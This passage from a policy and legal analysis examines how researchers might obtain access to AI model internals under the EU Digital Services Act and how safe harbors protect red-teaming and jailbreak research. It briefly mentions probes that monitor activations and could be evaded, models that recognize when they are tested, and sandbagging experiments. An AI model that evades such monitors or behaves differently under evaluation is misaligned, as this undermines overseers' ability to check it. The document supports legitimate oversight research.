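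Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) recount in *If at first you don't succeed* that their application failed on five of the seven conditions. The regulator wanted more evidence of their independence and security measures, a better justification for the data and time periods, and a clearer account of what they would publish. They also hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because they had submitted documents in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says that the regulator assesses only documents in English or Irish.

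Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and point out that they applied before the regulators had issued their guidance. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so less experienced applicants would probably do no better. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal filing by the whole university and to involve its lawyers and its data protection and security officers from the start. A small interpretability lab may not have such staff.

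Scientists who do get data will normally have a contract that stops them from sharing it outside their team, so reviewers may be unable to check the findings. The promise to publish results still gives vetted researchers more freedom than an expert whom the AI Office appoints under the AI Act.

By May 19, 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, and some were about AI features. Around June, the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* reported that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to demand data for a vetted researcher. Because most of the designated companies have their European base in Ireland, few researchers can have received non-public data by then.

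The Commission has enforced the rule on public data more firmly. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) attributes the fine to the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, an opaque archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to public data. The research violation therefore concerned information that X already showed its users, not its recommendation algorithm.

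That investigation took two years. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) adds that the Commission accepted binding promises from AliExpress in June 2025 and reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October, in cases that were all partly about public data. Companies have reason to take Article 40 seriously, but a researcher they obstruct may wait years for the Commission to act.

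### ChatGPT as a search engine

In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. By the time the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, on August 31, 2026, OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI's new duties start four months after the Commission notified it of the decision, in about January 2027.

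The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), a legal commentary, had argued six months earlier that ChatGPT fits this definition because a written answer based on web pages is one such format. The label is still awkward for a chatbot. Media researcher Axel Bruns observes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Act has no category for very large AI services.

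People also use ChatGPT for conversations that involve no search, and lawyers disagree about whether the designation covers those. The figure of 159.1 million covers users of the search feature, which suggests a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat as a precedent, since the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service. But they also note that the decision on ChatGPT doesn't appear to separate its functions.

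Article 34 may make the boundary less important. It requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably such a related system. Even if it isn't, they argue, the article covers how OpenAI designs and uses the model behind the search answers, from its training data to the ranking of its output.

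The argument about the model seems stronger than the one about chat. When ChatGPT searches the web, a language model reads the pages and writes the answer, so a political slant in that answer could come from the weights. A researcher could hardly study this risk thoroughly while treating the model as separate from the service. But a researcher studying whether ChatGPT flatters lonely users in long private conversations would need the broader reading.

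The same reasoning may already apply to Google. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated long before it designated ChatGPT, so researchers don't have to wait for a new decision before asking about the model that writes the overviews.

### Are weights and activations "data"?

Vetted researchers have a right of access to "data", a word that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by treating data as anonymized, aggregated datasets that they define in advance. Under the platforms' definition, an application for model internals would fail before anyone considered whether they were trade secrets.

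There is a good textual argument for a broader meaning of "data". Weights are numbers in a file, and activations are numbers that a computer can record, so both are data in the ordinary sense. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that authorities may sometimes need "training data and algorithms". Article 40 uses the same phrase, "access to data", for authorities and vetted researchers, and a word normally has the same meaning throughout an article.

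The procedure for trade secrets also supports this reading, since it would have little purpose if researchers could never request a secret. Under another recital, a provider's commercial interests shouldn't lead it to refuse data that the research needs. In its explanatory memorandum to the delegated act, the Commission promised researchers "previously undisclosed or under-disclosed data" (European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025)).

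OpenAI could answer that the drafters mentioned algorithms only when describing what authorities may demand. For researchers, they gave a much narrower example, the number of people who viewed a post before the platform removed it. Authorities can also make a company explain its algorithms, but researchers can't. It would be odd for lawmakers to deny researchers an explanation of an algorithm but give them the algorithm itself.

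The delegated act's examples also favor the company. They include users' profiles and comments, advertising prices, records of moderated content, "data used to personalise recommendations" and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. The example closest to model internals is "data on algorithmic or other content moderation systems", which may not include the systems themselves. However, the Commission expected the list to change as research needs change.

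Companies must also supply "architectural documentation" if researchers need it to understand the data. The phrase appears beside codebooks and changelogs, so it more naturally means a guide to how a database is organized than a description of a neural network's layers. A researcher who had already won access to activations could make a better case that it also covers the layers, because activations are hard to interpret without knowing which layer they came from.

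The word "data" is probably broad enough to cover weights, but a request for a copy of them would almost certainly fail. The applicant would have to show that having the whole file was necessary and proportionate, which would be hard because a host can run nearly every interpretability experiment without handing it over. The company could also cite the risk of theft, which is the kind of vulnerability the amendment procedure covers.

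Activations are less dangerous to share in small amounts, but they disappear when the model finishes running, so a company may have none to hand over. Under the delegated act, "the non-existence of the requested data" is a possible reason for an amendment. A researcher could reply that the company can produce activations at any time by running a prompt, but requiring that would turn a duty to share records into a duty to perform experiments. A regulator with little experience of such requests might well side with the company.

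### Requests short of the weights

Researchers have a better chance if they ask for something the company has already recorded.

| Request | Does the company have it? | Closest support in the rules | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of internal tests | Usually | The delegated act names A/B tests | The results reveal a secret testing method |
| Signals used to rank and choose sources | If it logs them | Data related to content recommendations | Website owners could use them to manipulate results |
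| Stored readings from a probe | Only if it runs one and keeps the readings | Data on moderation systems, if the probe serves that purpose | The readings could help people evade the probe |
| Activations for chosen prompts | No, it would have to run them | No close example | The data doesn't exist |
| Weights | Yes | The recital about authorities and algorithms | Theft, and more access than the project needs |

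The Dutch political scientist could learn a great deal from test results and ranking signals about how a search engine chooses its sources. If the company had compared two versions of its summaries and found that one cited fringe websites twice as often, the results could show whether it knowingly launched the worse version. But the scientist couldn't use the company's own evidence to find out what happened inside the model.

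Stored probe readings would come closer to opening models to researchers. Some companies now use probes to monitor their models' activations during ordinary use, and any readings they keep are ordinary records. A researcher could compare the readings with the model's replies to see how often the probe was wrong. But the company would still have chosen the probe and what it measured.

The scientist could propose that the company run 1,000 chosen election questions through the model, record one layer's activations and let the university fit a probe to them in a secure environment. The recordings would be small and wouldn't have to leave that environment. The regulator could consult independent experts on whether this was safe. These precautions would address most of a trade secret objection, but not the objection that the company has no such data.

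The scientist would also have to explain why questioning the search engine wasn't enough, because the regulator checks whether researchers could get suitable data elsewhere. The experiments on unlearning and sandbagging offer some support, but their clearest results came from fine-tuning rather than from reading activations. A skeptical regulator could conclude that activations might help but aren't necessary.

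Even a successful application would not cover an important part of the method. If a probe showed that the model's activations encoded a website's political leaning, researchers would want to alter those activations and see whether the citations changed. Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to data, but this test requires changing values inside a running model. To run it, they would need the company's cooperation or an unusually generous reading of the law.

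### Research and models outside the rules

The political scientist's project fits the Act because it concerns elections in the EU. Much interpretability research doesn't fit because it aims to understand how models work in general rather than to study a systemic risk. Research on flattery could qualify if the applicant connected it to users' mental health. Research on whether a model recognizes when it is being tested might qualify as a study of a company's safeguards if the company relied on such tests to show that the safeguards worked.

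The Act also doesn't give researchers access to many models, whatever the research topic. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated under the Act, so Claude had not been designated at that point. A company that sells a model only to developers, through an API, may not offer the public a platform or a search engine, even if hundreds of millions of people use apps built on the model.

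The company behind a designated search engine might rent a model in this way. If a vetted researcher asked for the activations behind the search engine's answers, the company could truthfully reply that it didn't have access to them, which is one of the two grounds for an amendment. The model's developer would have access, but might have no obligation to the researcher under the Act.

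## What would a researcher safe harbor change?

A researcher safe harbor is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow stated rules from lawsuits, account suspensions or both. It removes penalties for testing a model they can already use, whereas the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data they don't have. Companies have made such promises to security researchers for years, and in 2024 a group of AI researchers asked for the same protection when they study models.

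### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and 22 co-authors published their safe harbor proposal on March 5, 2024. They wanted each company to promise not to sue researchers and also not to close their accounts, since a promise not to sue wouldn't prevent a company from closing an account.

Under the legal promise, the company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for finding and reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

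Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it wrongly suspended. It could not limit research for being against the company's interests. To keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them API keys. Each institution would be responsible for misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar go-between for research on Meta's social media data.

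They also sketched a system of registration and appeals. Suppose a researcher registers a three-month study of whether jailbreaks make a chatbot give dangerous medical advice, and the company's software flags the account. The company would check that the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, that the prompts fit the registered topic and dates, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules. It could still suspend the account if it had other concerns, but it would have to give its reasons to the institution or the project's supervisor, and the researcher could appeal.

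In return for the safe harbor, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also keep a flaw's details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of the legal promise is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic's policies for security researchers both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise with that clause gives researchers little protection, because the company can escape it by doubting their motives.

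### The open letter and the companies' responses

An open letter released with the paper asked companies for the same two protections. It called for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, partly to ease concern about "companies selecting their own evaluators", according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* listed academics, artists, journalists and lawyers among the early signatories. In a later talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre put the number of signatories at about 350 and called the request "an easy lift" for companies.

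Most companies found this harder. OpenAI and Cohere had already made exceptions for some research, though Cohere's did not include an explicit promise not to sue. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original paper's finding that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

Companies have been more willing to fund researchers than to exempt them from usage policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) recorded that Anthropic offered safety researchers $1,000 or more in API credits but still applied its standard usage policies. A researcher could therefore lose their account for using those credits on an unauthorized jailbreak.

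In early 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy limited security researchers to actions "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish but wanted to coordinate the timing. OpenAI picked the outside testers for its network and decided which of them to use. Some worked as little as five to ten hours a year.

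### Flaw reports and HackerOne's framework

In 2025, Longpre and others widened the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who warns only one company leaves the rest exposed. The paper calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for the people who send them, and a central hub that shares the reports among companies, according to a summary by two of its coauthors, Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

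The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration of FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

HackerOne runs programs that invite outsiders to report flaws. On January 20, 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard legal promise that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others bring claims against them, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

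Under HackerOne's guidance, neither the company nor the researcher alone decides what counts as good faith. If they disagree, they should look to common practice in security research, though the guidance doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. A company can't withdraw protection retroactively from work that qualified for it.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies must choose to adopt the AI version. The guidance lists General Motors, John Deere and the British Ministry of Defence among organizations whose security programs have a safe harbor. Neither the guidance nor the launch coverage in SiliconANGLE and CyberScoop names an AI developer that has adopted the AI version.

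An adopter can also make promises only about AI systems it owns or controls. If a bank built a chatbot on Claude and adopted the framework, it could invite researchers to test the chatbot, but it couldn't waive Anthropic's terms for them.

### Protection in the EU Code and in draft laws

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made a stronger promise when they signed the EU's Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the outside evaluators who study their released models. The promise covers both testing and publication, so it combines the two promises Longpre and colleagues wanted.

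Evaluators must meet five conditions. They must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission, misuse confidential user data, or use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. They must not use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

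The Code's main weakness is that it protects only evaluators the company has given this access to, so someone who makes the same discovery through an ordinary account can't rely on the promise.

A law could protect researchers even if no company has chosen them. On July 29, 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on a bill that would let anyone look for security flaws in the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure. According to *Policy Pulse*, the ministry's explanatory note says organizations couldn't use the terms of their own programs to narrow researchers' rights to disclose flaws.

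*Policy Pulse* objects that protection under the Latvian bill would depend partly on what happened to the system, regardless of the researcher's intent. A careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile server crashed. The EU Code handles this better, since several of its conditions exclude only intentional harm. The bill also leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged. The ministry argues that permitted research wouldn't be a crime, but its opinion doesn't bind prosecutors or courts. The bill would help people who study AI models only if it covered the developer's systems.

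In July 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a defense bill with a section that would direct regulators to make sure certain federal contractors can receive reports of flaws in federal systems. According to *Policy Pulse*, the section does not protect the people who send those reports. The Senate's version of the bill has no equivalent section.

| | People covered | Acts covered | Protection from | Judge of good faith |
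|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Anyone who follows the disclosure policy | Looking for any flaw, including outputs the terms forbid | The company's lawsuits and suspensions | Independent reviewers or a court |
| HackerOne's AI framework | Anyone who tests an adopter's listed systems | Good-faith AI research | The adopter's lawsuits | Both sides, guided by common practice |
| EU Code | Evaluators the company selects | Testing and publishing | The company's legal and technical retaliation | None; five conditions on conduct |
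| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Security researchers | Good-faith security testing | Federal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors |
| Latvian bill | Anyone | Finding flaws in regulated systems | Uncertain for criminal charges | None; necessity and effects on the system |

### The precedent in security research

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging people for good-faith security research is the closest model for a government promise. Its definition of such research is close to the one in the Section 1201 exemption. Longpre and colleagues borrow this definition and extend it to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy forbids.

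The policy followed years of discussion between prosecutors and hackers. Leonard Bailey, a Justice Department lawyer who helped bring it about, said in a 2026 talk that the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting such research, according to *Policy Pulse*. If so, the policy probably changed few decisions about whom to charge, and any benefit came from reducing researchers' fear.

Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy had given security researchers the "comfort" to do their testing. This is plausible, but HackerOne makes money when companies invite more testing, and Cohen didn't offer a measurement. Comparing the number of flaws reported before and after 2022 wouldn't isolate the policy's effect, because HackerOne released its own safe harbor for security research that year and AI tools have since greatly increased the number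 of flaws people find. Cohen acknowledges in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that a lack of evidence about deterrence also contributed to the failure of the 2024 copyright exemption.

Companies may also be slower to welcome interpretability research than security research, which makes an enforceable promise more important. A company clearly benefits if a friendly hacker reports a security hole before a criminal uses it. It benefits less from a paper showing that its chatbot flatters users, especially if fixing the problem would make the product less popular.

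Cohen also noted that the 2022 policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how the policy applied to AI, and launched its own framework without further guidance.

### Attackers, rivals and prosecutors

Critics could object that a safe harbor would let someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon claim to be studying the model's safeguards. Several researchers who proposed the safe harbor reply, in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that it would protect only people who obey the law and follow strict disclosure rules. They add that bans on testing mainly discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

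This is a good reply to concerns about the legal promise, because a company can gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. But the company may need to block a dangerous account within minutes. An appeals process suits such cases better than an advance exemption, because the company can suspend the account first and restore it later. The suspension would still interrupt an innocent researcher's experiment. Longpre and colleagues admit that these trade-offs need more empirical study.

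Rivals who distill models are harder to exclude. Anthropic reported in 2026 that fraudsters had exploited its programs for education and security research, so a rival might well register a fake study. Making a university responsible for its API keys would give it a reason to check applicants. A company could also limit each project's protection to a stated number of prompts. That would stop copying on the scale Anthropic described, but not every form of imitation, because a student model can learn from as few examples as some legitimate studies collect.

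A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor would cover only civil claims, and that testing whether a model produces certain illegal images could itself be a crime. They want governments to issue guidance or, where necessary, pass laws. The promise could still help a researcher charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, who could use it to show that the company had authorized the test.

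A developer's safe harbor wouldn't stop other people from suing. If a test made an image generator reproduce a film frame, the studio that owned the film could still bring a copyright claim. The developer could confirm that the researcher acted in good faith, but the studio wouldn't have to drop its claim.

### What interpretability researchers would gain

For a closed model, a safe harbor would mainly help people who infer facts about its internals from its replies. Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI's permission before extracting part of its models, and a safe harbor would give similar permission to every qualifying researcher. What it covered would depend on its wording. A promise limited to flaws and unwanted behavior would cover showing that an API leaks a model's size, which is a security flaw, but might not cover measuring that size only to compare two models.

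A researcher who trains a small model to imitate a closed one would face the same uncertainty. The 2024 proposal would waive contract terms for the "limited purpose" of the protected research. That waiver could cover an imitation built to investigate a fault in the original. Releasing the imitation's weights would be harder to defend, because rivals could download them too. A company could remove much of the doubt by expressly allowing imitation models for research and stating whether researchers may share them.

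A safe harbor would also make publication safer, but the length of any required delay matters. The EU Code's limit of 30 business days, about six weeks, is less than half the usual 90 days in the 2024 proposal. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1, so a company can release a newer model before a 90-day delay ends.

Researchers who use open-weight models already have access to the internals, so they may need only protection. Longpre and colleagues observe that many researchers preferred Llama partly because they could test it on their own computers without losing an account, but also note that Meta's Llama 2 license could end if a model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. A safe harbor could protect researchers from losing their license this way.

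None of these promises would give researchers access to a closed model's activations, and Longpre and colleagues don't claim they would. They list missing logits, the lack of access to models before safety training, and unannounced model changes as separate obstacles. They call the technical safe harbor a "precondition" for broader participation if companies offer deeper access.

### A safe harbor for model internals

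Suppose a company lets a university lab record a model's activations to find out whether the model recognizes when it is being tested. Because the lab has permission, it no longer needs to worry much about the ban on reverse engineering. Its main risks are that the company will block the paper, sue over disclosed secrets, or end the lab's access after an embarrassing result.

Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbor into the agreements that govern evaluators who work inside companies. It would protect testing that stays within the agreed scope, as well as findings reported "through the agreed process". Brundage and colleagues also propose protecting auditors and independent researchers from losing access, and point out that companies could promise this by contract before any legislature acts. Neither promise would be enough for an independent lab if the agreed process let the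 company veto publication.

A better agreement would list the permitted operations, such as reading activations, changing them and computing gradients. Otherwise the company could treat an ordinary causal experiment as tampering. The agreement would also give advance consent to publish the findings, a probe's learned parameters, and a limited sample of activations. This consent would matter in court because disclosing a trade secret with its owner's permission isn't misappropriation.

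The company could still remove secrets identified in the agreement before the research began, such as an unpublished architecture. It would have 30 business days to object, and a reviewer chosen by both sides would settle disputes. It would also promise not to end access because of the results, and to keep the same version of the model available long enough for a second team to repeat the work. But a lab might struggle to prove that the company had refused its next application in retaliation.

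The EU Code already contains much of such a safe harbor, but its ban on retaliation isn't repeated in the appendix that mentions activations, gradients and logits. That appendix also requires outside evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it. The European Commission could repeat the ban in the appendix and specify what evaluators may publish in a future version of the Code.

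The lab would still need the company to grant it access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies. A company that disliked these terms could decline to sign the agreement, and the lab would have no activations and nothing to publish.
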